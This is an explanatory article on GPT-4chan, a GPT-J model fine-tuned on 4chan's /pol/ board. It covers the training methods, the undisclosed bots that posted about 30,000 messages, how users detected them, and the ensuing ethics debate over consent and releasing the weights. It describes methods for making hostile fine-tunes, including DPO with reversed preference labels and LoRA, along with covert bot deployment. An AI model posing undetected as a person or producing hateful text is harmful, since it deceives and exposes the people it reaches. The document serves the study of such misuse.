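# GPT-4chan and deliberately hostile fine-tunes of open language models

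## Fine-tuning, open-weight models and the /pol/ board

GPT-4chan was a language model made in 2022 by the engineer and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher. He trained GPT-J, a freely downloadable model, on more than three years of posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The name combines "GPT", a common label for language models of this type, with "4chan", and is unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-4.

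GPT-J is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training sets), run it on their own machine and train it further. Further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts is called fine-tuning. People mostly use it for ordinary tasks such as summarising articles or completing code, but it works just as well on hateful or contemptuous text, and the maker of an open-weight model cannot control which texts others use. A hostile fine-tune is a model that someone has deliberately fine-tuned to be toxic, contemptuous, misanthropic or malicious. A model's character, in this sense, is a pattern of tone, attitudes and apparent aims that stays stable across unrelated prompts. How easily fine-tuning produces a hostile character depends a good deal on the starting model and the form of the training data.

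### What the training does

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next. The penalty for a whole text, called the loss, is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it, given the tokens before it. A token at probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum; a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. Each training step shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the total. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the same objective with the sign reversed, as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise, and describe full fine-tuning as a move from the starting parameters Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ.

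Averaged over a corpus, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which tokens follow one another there. The formula contains no term for hatred, truth or politeness. If a certain phrase on a forum leads to an insult one time in five, a model that gives the insult a probability of 2 per cent has a large loss whenever the insult appears, and a model that gives it 60 per cent has a larger loss the other four times. A probability of 20 per cent gives the lowest average loss. To generate text, software repeatedly draws a token according to the model's probabilities and appends it. A model with a low loss on the forum's posts therefore insults people about as often as the forum's users do, and it also reproduces their slang, layout and stock opinions. Because fine-tuning starts from Φ₀, the model usually keeps much of its grammar and general knowledge.

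### Three ways to make a hostile fine-tune

A base model is trained only to predict text. A chat model is a base model trained further to answer as a helpful assistant and usually to refuse harmful requests.

Kilcher used the most direct method, continuing to train a base model on raw forum posts. Training counts every token of every post towards the loss, and the resulting model continues a thread as one of its posters might. Because the posts come from thousands of people, many of them arguing with each other, the model has no single speaker to imitate. Given a question, it may answer, mock the questioner or write the next five posts.

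A developer can instead fine-tune a chat model on questions paired with hostile answers. The loss is then typically computed only on the answer, given the question. Because the replies keep the same manner across varied questions, this training favours a consistent manner on any subject, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a character. It also has to work against any politeness the chat model's developers trained into it.

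The remaining route uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the hostile one marked as preferred. In direct preference optimisation, a common method of this kind, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( β [ log (p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log (p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the hostile answer, y⁻ the rejected polite one, and p₀ the model before this training; σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to p₀. The loss falls as the hostile answer gains probability relative to the polite one. If both answers give the same correct facts, they differ mostly in tone, so the training mainly changes tone. Makers of chat models use such pairs with the labels reversed to train models to be polite.

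All of these routes can change every parameter, but that takes a great deal of memory and produces a second model as large as the original. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids both costs. Much of a language model consists of matrices, grids of numbers that transform the signal passing through each layer. Hu and colleagues freeze an original matrix W₀ and add to it the product of two thin ones:

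W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width (the rank) of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original when training begins. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the method cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and, in one configuration, the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. People can therefore share a hostile character as a small file, and anyone who has the open weights can add it to them and subtract it again.

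Whether such a small add-on learns as much as full fine-tuning depends on the amount of data. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines reports from its own experiments that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but falls behind once a dataset exceeds the add-on's capacity. A few thousand hostile answers should be well within that capacity, though the company tested instruction-following and reasoning data, not changes in character. A hundred million forum posts are closer to the pretraining-like case where LoRA does worse. Even when the two methods perform equally well, they can change the model differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that they produce weight matrices with very different structures, so what researchers learn from the weights of a hostile model trained with one method may not apply to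 a model trained with the other.

Researchers judge the outcome with toxicity scoring and model judges. Toxicity scoring uses a classifier to rate how rude, hateful or threatening a text's wording is, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A model judge is a second language model that grades answers against written criteria. Researchers also intervene on the model through steering. While the model runs, they add or subtract a direction in its internal activations that is associated with a trait such as malice, and observe how the output changes.

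Researchers have usually measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google service that Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call the de facto standard for automated measurement. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, after which researchers will no longer be able to use it to rerun older measurements. A toxicity score also measures wording, so a courteous plan to hurt someone can score low and a friendly obscenity can score high.

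### The /pol/ board

Christopher Poole opened 4chan in October 2003, at age 15, and added /pol/ in 2011. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes how the site worked in January 2020, when it had 70 boards. A user starts a thread by posting an image and a message, and others reply, citing a post's number to answer it directly. Nobody needs an account, and nearly everyone posts as "Anonymous". This hides users' identities from one another, but the site logs their IP addresses.

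Every post on /pol/ also carries a poster ID, which links a user's messages only within a single thread, and a country flag. The site determines the flag from the poster's IP address, though users may choose a joke flag such as "Pirate" instead. Because 4chan blocks Tor and popular VPN services, the flags roughly indicate where posters are and take some effort to fake.

Each 4chan board holds a limited number of threads, and a new thread pushes out the one at the bottom of the list. A new post moves its thread to the top, but a /pol/ thread can move up this way only 300 times. 4chan archives threads that drop off the list and deletes them seven days later. Volunteer moderators called janitors remove some posts, but the rules are loose, and /pol/ serves as a containment board that keeps material distasteful even by 4chan's standards away from the rest of the site.

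/pol/ also has no likes or upvotes. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues, 2016) found that 57 per cent of posts on the board never receive a direct reply. It suggests that users may write as inflammatorily as they can because replies are the only reaction they can get, but it did not test this explanation.

Because of the deletions, anyone who wants the board's history has to copy it as it happens. Papasavva and colleagues checked the list of threads every five minutes and saved each thread after it dropped off the list. They collected 134.5 million posts from June 2016 to November 2019, about 112,000 a day. The collection later became GPT-4chan's training data.

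Estimates of how hateful /pol/ is depend on how hate is measured. Hine and colleagues matched 8.3 million /pol/ posts from the summer of 2016 against a crowdsourced list of more than 1,000 hate terms. They found at least one term in 12 per cent of posts, compared with 7.3 per cent on 4chan's international board, 6.3 per cent on its sports board and 2.2 per cent in a sample of tweets. They acknowledge that a word list counts ironic uses. It also misses hatred expressed in other words. For example, in September 2016 a /pol/ thread urged users to replace slurs with the names of technology companies to defeat Google's new anti-trolling software, and use of the word "google" on the board quickly rose to more than five times its normal rate.

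Papasavva and colleagues instead ran the posts in their dataset through Perspective. Thirty-seven per cent scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and 27 per cent scored above 0.5 for "severe toxicity", a stricter measure that is less sensitive to friendly swearing.

*Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Bermudez-Villalva, Mehrnezhad and Toreini, 2025) gives the newest count. It used a classifier to sort half a million posts, collected from May 2024 onwards, into kinds of hate. The classifier flagged 11.2 per cent of the posts. Racism made up 36 per cent of the flagged posts, religious hatred 23 per cent, hatred over sexual orientation 16 per cent and sexism 12 per cent. This breakdown is less trustworthy than the total. The classifier's makers had trained it on tweets, and its score averaged equally over the categories was only 0.58 out of 1, which suggests that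 it performed poorly on some of them. Bermudez-Villalva and colleagues also did not check its labels against posts labelled by hand.

The 12 and 11.2 per cent figures come from different methods eight years apart, so their closeness may be partly luck. The higher 37 per cent figure is easier to explain, since toxicity includes swearing and personal abuse that target no group. By each measure, most posts on /pol/ are neither hateful nor toxic. If the 2016 rate held throughout, a model that matched the board exactly would use a hate term in roughly one post in eight, and much of the rest of its output would be about elections and foreign news or arguments with other posters.

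### Precedents before 2022

4chan users had already helped to spoil an earlier chatbot, Microsoft's Tay, which talked with people on Twitter. Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 and apologised two days later for its "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). According to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*, 4chan users had banded together to send Tay offensive messages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) treats the episode as a case of poisoned training data. However, Neowin reported that users could tell Tay to repeat their words, and that some of the hateful tweets were such repetitions. Repeating a user's words involves no training, so Tay is poor evidence of how readily a model takes on a character.

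In 2019, the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism deliberately fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist text. OpenAI was then releasing the model in stages for fear of misuse, and the centre was one of its research partners. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, report that training GPT-2 on full-length manifestos took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine. The fine-tuned model answered most prompts with convincingly radical text, but always in the style of a manifesto, and a model tuned to one ideology could not easily be switched to another. In March 2020, Voué, De Smedt and De Pauw (2020), in *4chan & 8chan embeddings*, released word embeddings trained on over 30 million /pol/ messages from 4chan and its offshoot 8chan. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar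 lists for words used in similar contexts. They cannot write posts, and these were meant to help hate-speech detectors find unfamiliar slurs. By that September, McGuffie and Newhouse had found that the larger GPT-3 needed no fine-tuning. It gave neutral answers to questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory, then consistently conspiratorial ones to the same questions after a prompt with three slanted examples. They show samples but give no success rates. GPT-3 ran only through OpenAI's own service, with safeguards they considered strong, but they worried about an unregulated copycat.

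## How GPT-4chan was trained and what its bots did on /pol/

Kilcher used an existing archive of /pol/, which Papasavva and colleagues had published in 2020 for anyone to download. It contains 134.5 million posts in just under 3.4 million threads. The collecting software failed on 22 days, and it found nothing to copy for about 6 per cent of threads, apparently because janitors had already removed them for breaking the rules. The archive therefore slightly over-represents posts that the board's moderators tolerated.

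Each line of the file is one complete thread, with about 40 posts on average. The posts are in order and keep their numbers, so the file also preserves who was answering whom. It includes details of the images, such as their names and sizes, but not the images themselves. About 3.1 million posts (2.3 per cent) have no text, presumably because they contained only a picture, so they are blank to a text-only model.

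Papasavva and colleagues also used spaCy, a language-processing program, to label names, places, organisations and dates in the posts. Donald Trump was the most frequent name, appearing in 1.8 per cent of posts. Besides the two toxicity scores, they included Perspective's scores for inflammatory content, profanity, insult, obscenity and spam. Someone could use these scores to train a model on only the mildest posts or only the worst. Kilcher does not mention any such selection in his published description of the training.

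### Training on whole threads

GPT-J has six billion parameters and comes from EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers. Kilcher writes in *GPT-4chan*, the model card he posted as ykilcher on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that he fine-tuned GPT-J for one epoch, following its fine-tuning guide. An epoch is a single pass through the training data, so the model was trained on each post once.

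GPT-4chan memorized some passages even after a single pass through its training data. Kilcher announced the project on Reddit as ykilcher, in *This is the worst AI ever*. One reader there entered "My name is John", and the model produced the rest of a text that 4chan users like to paste into threads. The archive probably contains many copies of that text.

Kilcher also built the board's thread structure into the system, according to The Next Web. In outputs that readers pasted under the Reddit announcement, the model writes a series of numbered posts, many of which cite the number of an earlier post. In training, the model predicted each post, including which earlier post it answered, from the posts above it. A bot can therefore join a live thread by giving the model the posts so far and publishing what it writes next. Kilcher never released the code for his bots, so the exact steps are not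 public.

This format probably explains why the model could write coherently about events long after November 2019, which pleased Kilcher. The posts above its reply mentioned those events, so its training data did not need to include them.

The model card gives the intended use as reproducing text "according to the distribution of its input data". It also suggests using the model to detect toxic text, by comparing how likely a passage y is under GPT-4chan and under the original GPT-J. One way to write the comparison is

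score(y) = log p₄chan(y) − log p_GPT-J(y)

A positive score means that training on /pol/ made the passage more likely. Kilcher called his first results promising. However, any text typical of /pol/ tends to score high, including harmless slang, so the score would need checking against human judgements before anyone used it to measure toxicity. Kilcher also ran the model through a standard set of benchmarks and drew attention to its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers.

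In the model card, Kilcher strongly recommends against using the model in the real world without strict limits on "scope, impact, and duration". His own bots had already finished posting by the time he published the card.

### Ten bots and 30,000 posts

Input's *This AI posted on 4chan for days before being unmasked* traces the experiment to Elon Musk's claim that Twitter had far more bots than the 5 per cent it admitted. Kilcher wondered how much online discussion came from bots and decided to run some himself.

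Kilcher bought a 4chan membership, which exempts holders from the site's VPN block and a test meant to keep out bots. He made his posts appear to come from the Seychelles, so /pol/ displayed that country's flag beside them. Users came to call the poster "seychelles anon", according to The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile* (2022).

One commenter on Reddit dated the Seychelles posts to 16–19 May 2022, about two weeks before Kilcher revealed the project in a video on 3 June. The first bot ran for 48 hours, with nine others running alongside it for the last 24. Kilcher then switched them all off, made some changes and ran the bots for one more day.

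| Period | Bots | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1 | about 1,500 |
| Second 24 hours | 10 | about 15,000 |
| One more day, after changes | probably 10 | about 13,500 or more, by subtraction |
| Total | | over 30,000, in 7,000 threads |

News reports differ on the number of bots. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022) and a newsletter from the think tank Brookings give nine, while Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic* gives ten. The Next Web's timeline explains the difference, as nine bots were added to the first. Mellor (2022), in *This breaches every principle of human research ethics*, also writes of "nine more bots" and later of "the 10 bots". The post counts are consistent with ten bots, since Input gives 1,500 posts for the first day and Kilcher reported ten times as many, 15,000, for the second.

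Kilcher said those 15,000 posts made up more than 10 per cent of everything on /pol/ that day. This is plausible, since they would be 10 per cent of the around 150,000 posts a day that The Next Web reports, and 13 per cent of the archive's daily average of 112,300. But traffic varies a lot, and they would be less than 4 per cent of the 390,000 posts made on the day of the 2016 US presidential election. All the figures for the bots come from Kilcher's own account, and properly checking the percentage would require the board's total for that day in May.

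The bots posted in 7,000 threads, about four times in each. Users in the archive opened about 2,800 threads a day, so 7,000 is roughly two and a half days' worth, and the bots must have posted in a large share of the threads then active.

### How users found the bots out

A user who makes 1,500 posts in a day is posting every 58 seconds, day and night. On /pol/, such a user could ordinarily go unnoticed, because poster IDs link a person's messages only within one thread. People noticed this one because they kept seeing the flag of the Seychelles, which has only about 100,000 inhabitants, in different threads.

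Users started threads to work out who the poster was. Some suspected a bot, others a government agent, a police operation or a group of people working together. "It doesn't add up to a single anon, this is many, a team," wrote one user whom Mellor quotes. Those who believed the poster was human pointed to what it had written about itself, which included mentions of a "wife", according to Input, and a girlfriend, according to Brookings. The model probably received only the thread it was answering, so it would have had no record of what it had claimed elsewhere. Kilcher told The Verge that the bots made "somewhat incoherent statements about themselves".

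The Next Web and Mellor both name the blank posts as the biggest clue. Real users sometimes post a picture with no text. The model learned from the archive to leave the text empty, but it could not attach a picture, so its bots' posts were blank. If the bots left out text as often as users in the archive did, they would have made about 350 blank posts on the day they posted 15,000 times. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, instead stresses how often the bots posted. The two explanations are compatible, and neither has much to do with the quality of the writing. The main evidence that the posts came from bots was their flag, their pace and the lack of pictures.

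Engadget says many users took roughly two days to realise something was wrong, while *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022), an essay by a scholar of writing at the University of Pittsburgh, says a few days. Kilcher stopped the altered bots after a day, so it is unknown how long they would have lasted.

Kilcher also said that most users noticed only the Seychelles bot and missed the other nine. If true, this is the most impressive part of the trial, but it depends on which flags the other bots carried, which the reports leave unclear. The Verge writes as though all the bots appeared to come from the Seychelles. In that case, users who thought they had noticed one prolific poster had noticed all ten bots. If the other nine carried more common flags, they made thousands of posts each day without attracting much attention.

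Users went on accusing one another of being bots for days after the bots stopped posting, and "Seychelles" became slang on the board. "I'm not even sure I'm not a bot anymore," one wrote. It is hard to know how much of this suspicion Kilcher caused. Vee notes that /pol/ users regard federal infiltrators as a constant threat, and "shill", a word for someone paid to post, is among the characteristic words that Papasavva and colleagues extracted from the board's discussions in 2016, 2018 and 2019. Because users habitually call each other fakes, some will accuse a real bot by chance.

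### What the model wrote

In his video, Kilcher said the model captured the "offensiveness, nihilism, trolling, and deep distrust of any information whatsoever" of most posts on /pol/. When defending the project to Vice, he described his bots' posts as "by far the mildest, most timid content you'll find on 4chan". Outsiders had little evidence for judging which description was more accurate. According to Vee, the video shows only the model's blandest output. It advertises a second video with the raw material, but Reddit commenters who opened it found a practical joke.

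Better evidence comes from people who tried the model on Kilcher's public website. Several Reddit users typed only a greeting. One got a rant about immigrants and Black Americans, another a post by someone planning to attend an anti-immigration protest, and a third a self-introduction by a white nationalist. But the prompt "The meaning of life" produced a paragraph of self-help advice with a single swear word. One user found the model "pretty tame besides the racial slurs". The Brookings newsletter's writer asked the model for its opinion of women and of Black people and got dehumanising answers about both, but such questions are likely to produce the board's stock replies.

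These samples suggest that the training made the model often respond with hostility even to neutral openings, though not always. But they are anecdotal, since people are more likely to post a shocking result than a dull one, and nobody recorded how many attempts each user made.

Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, reported prompting GPT-4chan with four harmless tweets from her own feed. Writing as KCramer in *Decision to Post* on Hugging Face, she said three of the four produced content that was "off the rails". One reply was a single racial slur, and a sentence about climate change produced an antisemitic conspiracy theory. From this she reasoned that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' 30,000 posts were toxic.

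Her test supports the claim that harmless prompts could easily trigger offensive output from the model, but four attempts are too few to support the larger number. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three offensive results out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent, or about 5,800 to 29,800 posts out of 30,000.

More attempts would not have been enough, because the website's output differed from the bots'. One prompt on the website could return several posts. KCramer describes the slur as "one of the responding posts", so she seems to have counted a whole page as a failure if any post on it was offensive. If each page had five posts, and each post independently had a 24 per cent chance of being offensive, about three pages in four would contain at least one offensive post. Her prompts were also tweets, while the bots were continuing threads on /pol/,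 where the previous posts could be much milder or much worse than those tweets.

Perspective scores 37 per cent of the posts in the archive above 0.5 for toxicity. At that rate, about 11,000 of the bots' posts would score above 0.5. If the bots used hate terms as often as /pol/ users did in 2016, about 3,600 of their posts would contain one. These rough figures assume that the model copied the board faithfully, which only a measurement of the bots' posts could confirm. Kilcher logged the bots' exchanges with users, so he had the material to measure this, but he offered the logs only to researchers who contacted him.

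### The trial as an experiment

An early aim of the project was to write a paper on the bots' time on 4chan as a kind of Turing test, according to messages on Kilcher's public Discord server that Andrey Kurenkov read for an article in The Gradient. The plan was dropped at some point. Kurenkov cautions that the messages give only a partial picture, since people may also have discussed the project by voice. Kilcher later told Vice that he was a YouTuber and that the project was a prank.

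In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, knowing that one is a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Anyone can then count the right and wrong verdicts. Nobody told /pol/ users that a test was under way, and researchers soon condemned this as experimenting on people without their consent. The only verdicts came from users who chose to post one, and the others who read a bot's message may have believed it, doubted it or given it no thought.

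To measure whether users could tell the bots from humans, Kilcher would have needed to know how often they mistook bots for humans and humans for bots. If users accused real people of being bots as often as they accused the bots, they could not tell the difference, however many bots they correctly identified. A comparison group, such as human volunteers posting at the same pace under an equally rare flag, would also have helped. Kilcher could have used the logs alone to check whether the bots' posts drew direct replies more or less often than ordinary /pol/ posts, most of which get none.

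The trial shows that a six-billion-parameter model could pass as a person on an anonymous board for a day or two, at least with some readers. The setting made this fairly easy. Posts on /pol/ are often short, users have no profiles or history to inspect, and rudeness and sudden changes of subject are unsurprising. Much simpler programs have done something similar. A commenter on Kilcher's Reddit post recalled a chat-room bot that used no machine learning. It looked for a rare word in someone's message and replied with an old message containing the same word, and the commenter said it convinced dozens of people. Users in 2022 were also less prepared than they would be now. Kurenkov observed that even after users had identified a bot, they did not bring up the possibility of a language model.

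Nobody measured the bots' effect on readers, such as whether their beliefs changed, whether people in the affected threads became more hostile than people elsewhere, or whether anyone acted on what a bot had written. OECD's *AI Bot Trained on 4chan Floods Forum with Hate Speech* (2022), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, asserts that the bots "caused significant harm to online communities", but offers no measurement. Kilcher's assurance to Vice that nobody on 4chan was "even a bit hurt" is equally unsupported. The bots certainly put a large volume of text in front of people, a good deal of it presumably hateful, but claims that it persuaded, radicalised or harmed them would each need separate evidence.

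Training GPT-4chan took little effort. The whole project, including the bots, lasted about three months, and Kilcher told The Verge that the code for the bots was "engineering-wise the hard part". He trained the model using a free dataset, a free base model and a published guide. After one pass through the data, it often turned hostile when a user typed "hi". The model imitated /pol/ users well as a group. Its tone stayed consistent from one thread to the next, but the life story it presented apparently did not, and some prompts produced no hostility.

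## The objections from researchers and the response of Hugging Face

Kilcher trained GPT-4chan, let bots post its output on /pol/, and published the weights. Critics and defenders often argued about all three at once, so defenders would answer an attack on the bots by defending the training. Hardly any critics objected to the training, but many condemned the bots. Opinion was more evenly divided on publishing the weights, and Hugging Face, which hosted them, had to settle the question in a few days.

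### Training the model

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical doctor and AI safety researcher, started much of the debate. On 3 June 2022, the day Kilcher's video came out, Oakden-Rayner alerted Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at Hugging Face, to a model "explicitly designed to produce harmful content". Kilcher rejected that description, as Kurenkov recounts in The Gradient. His model card partly supports him, since it describes the aim as reproducing text from /pol/. But he also advertised the result as the most horrible model on the internet, and anyone who trains a model to imitate /pol/ knows that much of its output will be harmful.

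In the discussion that KCramer opened on Hugging Face, Oakden-Rayner agreed with her that there was nothing wrong with building a model from 4chan posts and testing how it behaved. Kurenkov lists four earlier papers that did similar work, using language models to generate hate speech that can help train hate-speech detectors. One of these, ToxiGen, publicly explained why the benefits were expected to outweigh the risk of misuse.

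Kurenkov found no written discussion of harms or ethics in the Discord channel for Kilcher's project, where most messages were about implementation and benchmark results. This is a fair criticism of how Kilcher prepared, but it is hardly an objection to the training itself, because a hateful model that stays on its maker's computer exposes no one else to its output.

### Letting the bots post

Oakden-Rayner's main complaint was that the people on /pol/ had not agreed to take part in the experiment. Medicine has strict rules about human experiments because researchers have a long history of harming marginalised people without their consent. Oakden-Rayner added that 4chan has many teenage users and known risks of radicalisation, and that no ethics board would have allowed the experiment.

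Oakden-Rayner did not say how many teenagers were involved, but the complaint about consent does not depend on that number or on proof of injury, because asking for consent is meant to let people refuse a risk before anyone knows how it will turn out.

Kilcher replied that the project was a prank, and that people on /pol/ expect both bots and foul language. As a prank, it did fall outside the formal rules. Kilcher worked on his own, as Vee points out, so no university review board had authority over him. But the reasons for the rules still apply, because readers had no more chance to refuse than if a university researcher had run the bots. "Prank" is also a loose description, since Kilcher had at first meant to write a paper.

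Kurenkov suspected a different motive and concluded that Kilcher either wanted to provoke people or knew that he would, while allowing that curiosity also drove the project. Kilcher had criticised AI ethics researchers several times before, and Discord messages show that he and his collaborators expected a negative reaction from them. A few days after the video, he tweeted that "AI Ethics people" were "just mad I Rick rolled them", a reference to the prank of tricking people into opening a Rick Astley song. The video drew 143,000 views within days, though Kilcher had not monetised it.

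Kilcher's point about expectations is better, because people who read /pol/ have chosen to read a lot of hatred, and a bot that imitates the board gives them more of the same. By Kilcher's count, bots wrote only a little over one post in ten even on the busiest day, which probably did not change a regular reader's experience very much.

His critics answered that small harms add up. Anna Rogers, a researcher in language processing, compared the effect on mental health to passive smoking. Another Twitter user, Jonathan Mannhart, compared Kilcher to a polluter who asks to see a specific case of lung cancer caused by his own smoke. They are right that harm can occur without an identifiable victim. However, epidemiologists have measured what smoke does to lungs, while nobody has measured how a few days of extra posts affect the readers of a board like this, so the analogy gives no reason to think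 the harm was large.

Kurenkov's verdict seems about right. He called Kilcher's actions harmful and unethical "to some extent", but not grossly so, and thought that even slight harm was wrong if done for entertainment or controversy. The expected harm was probably small, but Kilcher still deceived people for his own purposes, and he does not address that in his replies.

In 2025, a more careful experiment drew much the same complaints as Kilcher's had in 2022. Over several months ending early that year, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. They did not tell the users, and some comments claimed to come from invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators made the study public in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers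 decided not to publish their results. Unlike Kilcher, they had submitted their plans to a university ethics committee. They could also measure persuasion, because users of the forum mark the comments that change their minds. This made it a better experiment than Kilcher's, but the users still had not consented. The deception was arguably worse, since people go to r/changemyview for sincere argument and few go to /pol/ for that. The case also weakens Oakden-Rayner's prediction about ethics boards, because a study with undisclosed bots went ahead after a committee had reviewed it.

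### Publishing the weights

Oakden-Rayner wanted Hugging Face to restrict the model the way medical researchers restrict sensitive data. Applicants for such data describe their research and sign an agreement before getting access. For MIMIC, a collection of hospital records, they must also pass a course in research ethics. Oakden-Rayner argued that Kilcher's bots had already shown the risk.

Kilcher asked for "an actual, concrete instance of harm" that came from access to GPT-4chan and that nobody could have caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". He also argued that his experiment was not at issue on Hugging Face, which he had used only to store the model and its card.

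Kilcher's test, whether the model made possible a harm that was impossible before, is too easy to pass. Very few tools do that, so a maker could defend almost any release this way. He also proposed the test within days of the release, when there had been little time to misuse the model or notice misuse. Kurenkov compared this to giving out a malware toolkit and observing a few days later that nobody had yet reported an attack. The experiment was surely relevant to the hosting decision, since it was the best available evidence of what someone could do with the weights.

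Kurenkov asked how much effort the release saved. Kilcher had outlined how to build the model, released a trained copy and published code for running it on a server. Each would have helped someone who could program but knew little about machine learning. Kilcher accepted that the effect of more information "is never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant here. He said that he had withheld the code for the bots, that most websites have logins that would block his method of posting, and that even 4chan had eventually blocked him.

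Much of this is persuasive. The /pol/ archive, GPT-J and the fine-tuning guide were all free, and Kurenkov conceded that someone with the right skills could have built a hate-speech bot from the archive. Kilcher said the bots were the hardest part of the engineering. The Georgetown Law Technology Review's *Why Section 230 reformers should start paying attention to social code platforms* goes too far in suggesting that any user could download the model and flood the internet with hateful comments. Anyone who downloaded it would still have had to write software to post the comments, find accounts and get past each site's defences.

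But Kilcher also defended the release as useful to researchers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it made no significant difference. Researchers could also have trained the model themselves, so the release saved them only the time and computing needed for training. It saved the same for anyone with worse intentions. If that saving was large enough to justify publishing the weights, it was also large enough to be a reason to care who got them.

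Restricted access would have kept most of the benefit of releasing the model. Kurenkov pointed out that Kilcher was already asking researchers to contact him for the bots' logs and could have handled the weights the same way. Kilcher approached Hugging Face before publishing. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, later wrote that the gating feature had not been ready and that the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait. Hugging Face was therefore partly at fault, though Kilcher could have kept the weights off the site until the feature was ready.

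Using an open-weight model also removed a safeguard. Vee cites a tweet in which Kathryn Cramer told Kilcher that OpenAI would have banned him for trying this with GPT-3, and that he used GPT-J as a workaround. When a model runs only on its maker's servers, the maker can cut off a user who misbehaves. EleutherAI could not do this once people had downloaded GPT-J, and after 3 June neither Kilcher nor Hugging Face had much control over GPT-4chan.

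After the exchange with Kilcher on Twitter, Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages. Oakden-Rayner posted a summary of them on 9 June and described them as the consequence of speaking out against unethical behaviour in AI. Kilcher condemned the messages. They are the clearest harm to an identifiable person in the affair, though they came from the dispute and there is no sign that the model wrote any of them.

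### The statement by Liang and Reich

On 21 June, the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang and philosopher Rob Reich circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". By 5 July it had 360 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and researchers from Google, Microsoft, Meta, DeepMind and OpenAI.

Liang and Reich distinguished training the model from deploying it more carefully than most people had. They accepted that training on hateful text could be justified, for instance to study such text or build detectors for it, but they condemned the deployment. Kilcher had run undisclosed bots on a board that Liang and Reich linked to white-supremacist violence, including the mass shooting in Buffalo the month before. They held that this met no test of reasonableness and undermined the responsible practice of AI science.

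They made no separate argument about publishing the weights. Vee describes the statement as a censure of the model's release, and she considers both the release and the deception violations of standard research ethics. But the statement's wording is narrower than her description, and a person could sign it and still think Hugging Face should have left the model up for anyone to download.

In their statement, Liang and Reich wrote that the AI community lacked norms for the responsible development and deployment of such models, yet they asked its members to condemn a clearly irresponsible practice. If there were no norms, it is not obvious which one Kilcher broke. He probably broke an older rule, from medicine and psychology, against experimenting on people without telling them. That rule does not depend on any agreement about language models.

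Vee doubted that there was an "AI community" to speak for. The signatories mostly came from universities and large companies, while free models, datasets and courses had brought thousands and perhaps millions of other people into the field. She saw the statement as a few hundred people with credentials addressing a much larger group who had none. Nobody had asked this group to agree to any guidelines, and it was unclear who would have the right to write them.

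She also asked how far responsibility for the model's language extended. Her list of candidates included Kilcher, the anonymous posters, the researchers who collected their posts, OpenAI for developing powerful language models, and Hugging Face. Two of the researchers who had made the /pol/ archive, Antonis Papasavva and Savvas Zannettou, signed the statement against Kilcher. Their position is consistent if, as the statement implies, providing material for research differs from running undisclosed bots. It would be harder to defend if they had objected to Kilcher making hateful material easy to get, because the archive did that too.

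Some people were also uneasy about so many researchers criticizing one man. Before the statement appeared, a defender of Kilcher on Twitter hoped that the "safety people" would not bully and silence independent researchers. Kurenkov, who thought Kilcher was in the wrong, hoped that his own article would not lead to further criticism of him on Twitter, and expected Kilcher's fans to dismiss the criticism as an attempt to cancel him. Kurenkov still signed the statement later. Its signatories had far more standing in the field than Kilcher, and it named him even though nobody had shown serious injury. But Liang and Reich asked only for censure, not for a ban, a punishment or any new restriction on independent researchers, and a public statement was one of the few responses available to people who had no authority over him.

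### How Hugging Face handled the model

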